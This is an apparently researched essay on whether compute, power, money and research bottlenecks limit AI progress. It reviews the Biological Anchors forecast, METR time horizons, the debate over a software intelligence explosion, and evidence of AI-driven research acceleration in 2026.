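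Landauer's minimum lets us set an upper bound on the brain's computing speed without knowing how neurons work. With 20 watts, a brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful FLOP involves erasing at least one bit, the brain can do at most about 7 × 10^21 useful FLOPs a second.

There are good reasons to doubt the lower figures. A single neuron's branches may do much more processing than 100 FLOP per signal can capture, and slow chemical changes may matter as well. The estimate could also be too high, because copying how the brain works may take far more computation than doing the same tasks another way, as a pocket calculator does with arithmetic. FLOP counts also leave out memory. With 10^14 synapses at one byte each, a brain stores 100 terabytes where it uses them, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. On Carlsmith's middle figure, one H100 can do enough arithmetic to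 match a brain, but it would need 1,250 times as much memory. The estimate also leaves out the work of finding the software, which matters for forecasts based on the brain.

Dettmers uses the brain to argue that intelligence has hit a physical boundary. He says a pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and her gut could not supply enough energy if they were larger. If he is right, this limits animals, which get their energy from food, but a data centre with a gigawatt of power has the energy budget of 50 million brains.

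### Chips, power and money up to 2030

A supply of chips and electricity can run out long before physics intervenes. The largest AI data centres have grown very quickly, according to Epoch AI, which measures them by the number of H100 chips that would give the same computing power:

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
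| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | 3.7 million |

The record tripled in the year after Dettmers's essay, and Fu was right that the newest hardware had not yet had its effect. Running at 20 per cent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 39 days. But growth looks set to slow. The record had been doubling every seven months, and the planned sites imply a doubling time of 10 or 11 months. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so companies have little time left to add larger ones before 2028.

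The computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. As a result, the share of the world's AI chips that the largest run needs roughly doubles each year.

By a rough calculation, a training run of 10^27 FLOP that lasts 100 days at 20 per cent of peak performance occupies about 580,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. If that total has since grown 2.6-fold, the run uses about 1.5 per cent of it. If that share then doubles every year, one run would use 24 per cent at the end of 2030. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of all AI compute in 2025, and they need most of it for other work, such as serving customers. Epoch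 AI reaches a similar conclusion. For scaling to continue, companies would have to build computing capacity faster, and they already invest nearly $1 trillion a year in AI.

Power is a similar constraint. The same run draws about 0.4 gigawatts, judging by the newest sites. If compute grows fivefold each year and chips become 29 per cent more efficient each year, a run of the same length would need about 90 gigawatts at the end of 2030, nearly a fifth of average US electricity use. No company could plausibly get that much. But if developers also doubled their chip utilisation, trained for three times as long and switched to number formats half as long, the requirement would drop to about 7 gigawatts. The one-off savings that Fu described could therefore determine whether the trend lasts until 2030, though they would do little to sustain it over the following decade.

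Memory is scarce as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Processor factories had spare capacity. This fits Dettmers's view that memory is the hard part, though a shortage of factories is a cost limit that building more can remove. Production is still growing fast in places. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2's total.

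Money may be the tightest limit. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site had cost about $35 billion by the time it reached roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. A single company can grow like this by taking a larger share of total investment, but the whole industry cannot. If the industry's investment of $1 trillion a year grew 3.5-fold annually, as training costs have, it would reach $12 trillion in two years, about a tenth of the world economy.

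The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts, considers it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow because of bottlenecks such as data or energy, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply if AI starts to accelerate AI research. Epoch AI expects current trends in compute, power and spending to continue through 2030. The calculations above suggest that training compute can keep growing fivefold a year until then only if several conditions are favourable at once. Growth of two- or threefold a year would depend much less on such conditions, and would still multiply the compute used in the largest training run by 16 to 81 in four years.

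Customers also compete for the chips. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, especially for agents that work with long texts. It expected prices for the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models, which would soon match today's frontier. Higher prices would slow the spread of new abilities more than their development.

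### Why efficiency may not reduce energy use

Better chips and methods reduce the energy needed for each task, but total energy use can still rise. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that between 2010 and 2018, data centres' computation grew by 550 per cent while their electricity use grew by only about 6 per cent, so the energy per unit of computation fell about sixfold. Demand for services such as search and video also eventually levelled off, because people have limited time to use them.

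Wiesner and colleagues argue that reasoning models remove this natural limit. A person can watch only one film at a time, but a model can always think for longer, try more solutions or generate more of its own training problems. Any efficiency gain can therefore be used for more computation. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

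Whether energy use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor g, the price of computation falls by the same factor, and demand grows by g^ε. Energy use then changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1)

If efficiency improves tenfold, energy use falls by 37 per cent when ε, the price elasticity of demand, is 0.8 and rises by 58 per cent when it is 1.2. Recent experience suggests a value above 1, because AI companies' spending on compute has multiplied while the price of any given ability has dropped. But better models also attracted new customers during this time, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from lower prices.

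The claim that demand is unbounded is too strong. Longer reasoning brings diminishing improvements, and at some point customers will not pay for more. Wiesner and colleagues also say that hardware efficiency is approaching physical limits. They are right about cooling and other overheads, which in the best data centres add only about 10 per cent to the energy used by the computers. But the estimate of a further 200-fold gain for the chips themselves suggests that they can still become much more efficient.

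They fear that extra computation will remain worthwhile and that companies will keep buying it, whereas Dettmers expects it to stop being worthwhile. They recommend taxing the environmental damage or capping total energy use. A tax would let demand continue wherever customers valued the result enough to pay the higher price. Under a fixed cap, developers could add computation only by using energy more efficiently. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate for graphics chips, developers' physical compute would grow by about 29 per cent a year instead of fivefold, and further progress would depend mostly on better algorithms and data.

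## The Biological Anchors forecast, checked against what happened

If AI capabilities are limited mainly by the cost of compute, a forecaster can estimate how much computation human-level ability takes and when somebody will be able to afford it. The most detailed forecast of this kind is Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Her median date for AI that transforms the world was about 2050. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner, and one badly estimated growth rate explains a large part of the difference.

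### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec had made a simpler forecast in 1997. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers get faster computers. To estimate the speed needed to match the brain, Moravec compared the retina with robot vision programs. A retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the brain, and expected $1,000 computers to reach that speed in the 2020s.

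The hardware forecast was close. An H100 chip at $30,000 provides about 3 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second for each $1,000, and the newest chips provide more than twice that. But Moravec's figure is for running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. Such a computer would perform about 10^24 operations in 100 days, which is three times GPT-3's training compute but a thousandth of that used in today's largest training run.

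His figure for the brain also rose a hundredfold over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls starting in the 1970s with 10^12 operations a second. Computers were doubling in speed every year when he wrote his 1997 paper, and at that pace a hundredfold error shifts the forecast date by less than seven years. An error in the doubling time affects the date much more.

### From six anchors to one date

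Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to her report divides the calculation in two. One half estimates R, the training compute such a model would need with the methods of 2020. The other half projects what developers can afford. If S is the money spent on the largest training run in year t, P the price of one FLOP and G the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020, the model becomes affordable in the first year when

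G(t) × S(t) / P(t) ≥ R

The left side is effective compute.

To estimate R, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and asked how much had gone into "training" it. Her six answers are the biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. For this, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

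Three neural network anchors assume a model that uses about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, and use scaling laws to estimate how much experience it needs. They differ in the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A guess at the next word can be judged in about a second, while a change in how to run a company might take years to judge. The genome anchor also uses the brain's computing speed, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

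| Anchor | Horizon | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | – | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | – | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

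These medians include a lot of judgement. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP a second, the middle of the usual estimates, would use only 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra moved the lifetime anchor far above that, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts and partly because a low figure would imply that AI systems at the time should already have been transformative.

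On the affordability side, she assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three. After a rapid rise until 2025, spending would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. Taking 2.5 years for efficiency too, effective compute after 2025 would grow each year by a factor of

2^(1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2) ≈ 2.5

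The full calculation put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100.

### Effective compute grew three times as fast

In 2025 John Crox compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since, and Scott Alexander reported the result in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Both forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation. However, they did not account for training runs getting longer, and they expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

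Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, crossing it takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time is corrected:

| Physical compute per year | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (expected) | 1.3 (expected) | 3.6 | 22 |
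| 3.6 (measured) | 1.3 (expected) | 4.7 | 18 |
| 2.8 (expected) | 3.0 (measured) | 8.3 | 13 |
| 3.6 (measured) | 3.0 (measured) | 10.7 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the ten excess years.

The starting figure of 3.6 is probably too high. Davidson's model originally had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's assumptions give the same rate for the years after 2025. At that rate, the crossing takes about 30 years and ends around 2050, close to her published date. The match is partly luck, since she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending reached its cap.

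Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, which implies that efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on a benchmark like ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. At the unadjusted rate, the crossing would still have taken 18 years. She wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of her forecast.

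Alexander attributes the error to the difference between an easy old task and harder frontier work, where more improvements remain to be found. That may be right, but growing budgets also account for some of the threefold rate, and other estimates give very different dates. Anson Ho now guesses that algorithms improve tenfold a year once later stages of training are included. If so, and if physical compute grows fivefold a year, the crossing comes only seven years after 2020.

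### Whether a brain can anchor anything

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, what people know about building minds, and how much compute they would need to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available compute. He said nobody would have predicted AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. He thought machines and brains differ as much in how they use computation as in how they use energy, so a count of the brain's operations is no better guide to when AGI will arrive.

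The comparison is unfair in one respect, because scaling laws relate a network's training compute to its performance and there is no similar law for watts. But we can't tell from scaling laws what loss a transformative model needs, so the biological part of the forecast remains a guess.

Alexander answers that the anchors hardly matter over twelve orders of magnitude, because the highest and lowest cancel out. Removing the lifetime and evolution anchors does leave the median within the medium-horizon anchor, but the short- and long-horizon medians are five orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that gap is nine years, almost as large as the effect of correcting the growth rates.

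Yudkowsky also expected some new paradigm to make the calculation obsolete. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Models have since gone far beyond that level, but developers also changed the training methods, so nobody has tested exactly the design he had in mind. Alexander sees no change since 2020 big enough to count as the paradigm shift Yudkowsky predicted.

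Some of Yudkowsky's narrower points have held up better. He wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning, such as better mixture-of-experts models, would upset the forecast if it more than halved the compute required every two years. Developers have since adopted mixture-of-experts models, and the compute required has fallen faster than that. He also proposed testing Cotra's rate on past data. Her rate implied that 2017 methods, without the transformer, could match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from experiments that the transformer's advantage was 77-fold at 2017 budgets. That figure is extrapolated, but a smaller version of the experiments was possible in 2020 and would have shown that the assumed rate was too slow.

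*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objects that Yudkowsky mostly criticises assumptions the report doesn't make. Holden Karnofsky makes a related defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that training one enormous model with known methods is a wasteful route to AGI, so the year when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date. AGI in 2030 would be consistent with that bound. But the report also gave probabilities for early dates, and a reader who planned around its 8 per cent chance of AGI before 2030 was relying on more than a bound.

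### How much rests on one parameter

At the measured growth rates, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the crossing takes 12 years. Without the 1.5-fold yearly gain in AI chip performance per dollar, effective compute would grow about 7-fold a year and the crossing would take 14 years. Without better algorithms, it would take 22 years. These figures suggest that the blogger Nostalgebraist, whom Alexander quotes, was wrong to call the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law would matter more in a slower forecast, because spending cannot keep multiplying for decades.

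Nostalgebraist's more important criticism, made almost in passing, was that the rate for algorithms came from one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research identified the underlying problem, that the model used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, although both were uncertain. If Cotra had given equal weight to 1.3-fold and 3-fold progress in algorithms, half of her forecasts would have crossed the twelve orders of magnitude in 13 years instead of 22, and she would have reported a substantial chance of transformative AI by the early 2030s.

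*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues more broadly that the report should hardly reduce anyone's uncertainty, because its anchors together span more than 20 orders of magnitude. The strength of this objection also depends on the growth rate. Growth of 20 orders of magnitude takes 36 years at the expected rate but only 19 at the measured one, so uncertainty about the requirement matters less when growth is faster.

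A forecaster in 2020 should have accepted the form of the Biological Anchors calculation but distrusted the date it produced. Readers could see this from the report, because it identified its weakest input and let them change it.

### What agreement with current expectations shows

Alexander thinks the model did well apart from that input. He writes that when Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave AGI in 2030, in line with what people now expect. But Crox also lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, based on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to support with evidence. The new growth rates alone moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement accounted for the rest of the shift.

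Even an exact match between Cotra's forecast and people's current expectations would be weak confirmation, because AGI hasn't arrived yet and neither can be checked against a real date. Those expectations come partly from the same trends in compute, and some forecasters built their own models on Cotra's, so their agreement doesn't show that the forecast is right.

A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 went further and judged the forecast wrong. The critic argued that averaging several anchors cannot help if the method that produces them is disconnected from reality, and took the counting of nematodes' computation as a sign that it was. The critic gave the example of a physicist's rough estimate. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one factor is wrong by a factor of a million,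 careful work on the others is wasted.

This is a fair warning about R, which nobody has measured. The warning doesn't apply to the inputs people could check, and the estimates for two of the main ones were close. The critic's verdict on the date is premature for the same reason as Alexander's approval.

The critic's other argument is about reasoning models, which improve by using more inference compute. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times GPT-4's training compute, a much smaller increase than between earlier generations. Cotra's model does not include gains from thinking longer. Alexander treats these gains as a small kink, but they visibly affected the pace of progress. Thinking longer still takes compute, so the gains support the view that ability depends on compute, while showing that training compute is only part of what is needed.

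It will soon be possible to test the anchors themselves. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, today's largest training run, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, is equivalent to about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is already a hundred times the median of the lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet changed the world as the Industrial Revolution did. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3 onwards, it would pass the long-horizon median around 2033. By then it would have passed the medians of anchors that together carry 80 per cent of the weight. If there were still no transformative AI several years later, the biological estimates would look badly wrong.

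### Forecasters who expected a different limit

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that theory was missing. He joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. A forecaster who agreed with him would have ignored graphs of computing power and tried to count breakthroughs. If five were needed and one came every ten years, AGI would be 50 years away, but nobody knew how many were needed or how often they would come.

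Such a forecaster would have had little reason to expect the progress that followed GPT-3, much of which came from larger budgets. McCarthy could still be right that a small computer would be enough for someone who knew how to program it, and Yudkowsky believes something similar about a home computer from 1995. Both claims are about what is possible in principle, and neither includes a date.

Someone who believed AI was limited in principle would have expected no amount of effective compute to be enough. That person could have made a useful forecast by listing tasks on which machines would still score zero as spending rose. Cotra assigned a 10 per cent probability to "all anchors too low", which gave this view some weight without committing her to it.

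A third forecaster might have thought data was the constraint, especially for physical work. For robots, this was a better guide than compute alone, because the largest robot models use very little of the compute their developers own.

### Extrapolating capability directly

Newer methods try to avoid the question of how much compute AGI needs by measuring what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from Epoch AI's collection of 59 benchmarks into one number for each of 264 models. In its simplest form, a model with ability C is expected to score

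1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where a is how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting all the scores together estimates C for every model and D and a for every benchmark. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both, and the index keeps working after models have mastered the older tests.

The index's formula doesn't include compute, so the index can be used to check whether capability follows compute. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year throughout, the yearly rises that Epoch AI measures, 6 points without reasoning and 14 with it, come to about 5 and 12 points for every tenfold increase. A forecast like Cotra's requires a fixed relationship between effective training compute and capability, and there isn't one. The index doesn't give a date for AGI either, because nobody knows which score would count as AGI,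 and that unknown score takes the place of R.

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed half the time, have a more natural unit. To find them, METR fits a curve for an agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a six-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 90-minute tasks.

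These horizons are easy to confuse with Cotra's, which describe how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token, with feedback after each one, went on to do tasks lasting hours, which supports her short-horizon anchor. Alexander treats that anchor as ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and AGI has not arrived, but its median of 10^32 FLOP is still about a hundred times the effective compute of today's largest run.

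In early 2026 the best agents had a time horizon of about six hours, and it was doubling roughly every five months. At that pace it would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in early 2028 and a year of work in the second half of 2029. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once it can handle projects of a few weeks to a few months. Alexander warns that the corresponding time horizon on METR's graph might be quite different, since real work is messier than test tasks.

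The AI Futures Project's timelines model for *AI 2027* also allowed for the possibility that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time, eight doublings take 28 months instead of 40, and the formula reaches an infinite horizon after 50 months. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that the main correction made after the critique would have moved the median date for a superhuman programmer back by about nine months. The choice between steady and accelerating doublings can easily change a forecast by more than that.

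Extrapolating a trend in time horizons requires no theory of the brain, but it does assume that the budgets behind the trend keep growing as they have. Suppose horizons depend on effective compute, and they double every five months while effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Each doubling then takes about three times as much effective compute. If physical compute grew only twofold a year and efficiency still tripled annually, the doubling time would lengthen to about seven and a half months. Horizons would then take more than five years, instead of three and a half, to grow from six hours to a year of work. Smaller budgets might also slow efficiency gains, which would cause further delay.

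## Whether automated AI research is held back by compute

If AI systems do AI research themselves, efficiency might keep rising even when budgets for chips stop growing. Whether it does depends on what limits research now. Researchers come up with ideas for training better models and write the code, but they also have to test each idea by training a model, which takes compute. If research is limited mainly by ideas and code, millions of automated researchers would speed it up enormously, but if it is limited mainly by experiments, most of them would be waiting for chips.

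Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues for a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In this loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make better AI systems, which find further algorithms sooner. Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's forecasting model, defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. At about 70-fold per GPT generation, that equals between two and three generations of progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that experts disagree wildly about whether this will happen.

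### Research labour and compute in one formula

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights it is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

- L is research labour, human or automated.
- K is the compute available for experiments.
- Y is the pace of research.
- ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

All three quantities equal 1 today. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into Y = √(LK), called the Cobb–Douglas form, and labour alone can raise the pace without limit. When ρ is negative, it cannot. With compute fixed at 1 and labour growing without end, L^ρ shrinks to nothing and the pace approaches

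(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, research goes at about the same pace for any ρ between 0 and −0.5, so modest speed-ups are weak evidence of where the ceiling is. The ceiling can also be very far away. If ρ is −0.2, the maximum pace is 32 times today's, and reaching half of that takes almost 14,000 times today's labour.

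### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used a decade of data on four leading AI companies to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. They inferred this from how the companies responded to changes in relative prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will buy much more compute per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change the mix. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response, and a value above 1 means that ρ is positive and there is no ceiling.

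Whether labour and compute look like substitutes depends on how the model measures compute. They looked like good substitutes in the specification that counts compute in the ordinary way, but like strong complements in the one that counts experiments of nearly frontier size instead. If they are strong complements, extra labour would achieve little without extra experiments.

The difference comes from what an experiment has to be. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 per cent of the compute of a frontier training run. A company with total compute C_t and a frontier run of size C_f can then afford

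E = 100 × C_t/C_f

experiments. If its total compute and its largest run both grow a hundredfold, E stays the same. The company has a hundred times the compute, but on this measure it can't test any more ideas than before. The data cannot tell a forecaster which measure is right, because that depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models.

### Davidson's case for weak bottlenecks

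Davidson thinks compute will slow an intelligence explosion less than the pessimistic values of ρ imply. He argues that better researchers can design more informative experiments and run them more quickly, and that other sciences have not reached a point where additional research effort became useless. He also argues that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments should have fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

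This last argument is weaker for a single company. A company whose spending on a model grew from $1 million to $100 million could have kept devoting half its training compute to 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of its largest run. Near-frontier experiments would then never have become scarce, so they could still be essential. Davidson suspects that companies did let their largest runs take a growing share of their compute, but says he isn't confident.

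A critic of the CES model made a stronger historical argument for Davidson's side. Since AlexNet, the compute available for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If ρ were well below zero, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper. Neither has happened. Davidson accepted that this evidence counts against the simple model and suggests that ρ is above −0.2, but he noted that the argument is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed so little.

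The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips and staff who think ten times more slowly. Most people would expect it to fall far behind. It would be odd if thinking speed mattered that much up to the level of today's staff and then suddenly stopped mattering, so staff who think ten times faster should also help a lot. A defender of the bottleneck can answer that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. But Davidson considers the example the best argument against the near-frontier version, and it makes very low values of ρ hard to believe.

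Automated AI research would have another bottleneck even with plenty of chips, because experiments have to run in sequence when the result of one determines the design of the next. If an experiment takes a week, adding more researchers won't make it finish sooner.

### When the yardstick grows with the budget

Diminishing returns can stop the feedback loop even if compute doesn't. Models of the explosion describe them with a ratio:

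r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as much automated research. The next doubling then takes 11 per cent less time if r is 1.2, but 19 per cent more if r is 0.8, in which case progress slows. These figures assume that research needs only labour. In the Cobb–Douglas form with compute fixed, doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by only √2, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate.

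Estimates of r can be too high because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some algorithms save more compute at larger scales. Compute budgets grew quickly in the past, so part of the measured gain from these algorithms came from that growth and would disappear if the number of chips were fixed. Using their data, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, doubling every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Using the slower rate would cut r roughly in half.

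Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but argues that it makes little difference to the figures AI companies probably use. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of the larger compute budget, the company should train a model with the new algorithms on only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain that matters for a software intelligence explosion is a factor of 2.5.

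Going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. An r of 1.3 would drop to just under 1, so the correction in Davidson's example is large enough to matter when r is near the threshold. But he guesses that companies measure progress every few months, not once a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only 1.5-fold in three months, so each new algorithm's contribution is overstated only slightly before the next comparison. He asks companies to publish their measurements, since outsiders can't check this.

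A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Researchers may never run a large experiment on an algorithm that looks useless in small ones. If the supply of chips is fixed, automated researchers might run out of ideas that their experiments can reveal, even if every past gain was measured perfectly. Forethought points out that this dependence on scale could also make an intelligence explosion more likely, because larger compute budgets may have made available many algorithms that people have hardly explored.

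### What automated researchers managed in 2026

METR compared what it costs AI agents and people to improve a training method. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent working alone. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two prolific contributors estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500. It had agents make six attempts to beat a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026.

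After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. A $3,000 horizon corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 per cent, or one second. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to lucky timings and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70 per cent of their changes.

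METR doesn't think compute was the obstacle for its agents, even though experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most attempts. The agents had constant access to four servers of H100 chips and probably ran wasteful experiments, and cheaper experiments would hardly have changed the result. METR explains such results with a model of apple-picking, in which an agent can find only some kinds of improvement. The agent beats people on a small budget, but running it again gains little because it has already found the improvements it can reach. By some measures NanoGPT training has become 700 times as efficient since GPT-2, so there were probably still improvements to find, and the agents seem to have lacked good ideas. The test doesn't cover people and agents working together, which METR expects to work much better in some cases, and a NanoGPT model is far smaller than frontier models.

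Most of the evidence on how much AI raises people's productivity comes from their own estimates. METR cites a gain of about fourfold from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests, and about twofold from its own study. Both figures come with strong cautions. In a survey for the same system card, 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would provide better evidence, but METR thinks it would be very difficult to run.

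Companies also count the code they produce, but code is hard to convert into an amount of research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex tool merged very demanding code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year.

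### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most important evidence is about the pace of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied a leading developer unusually closely. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

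Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have risen on METR's main measure 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for models the company has not released. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may arise because the index understates the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

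METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that this includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether compute holds research back.

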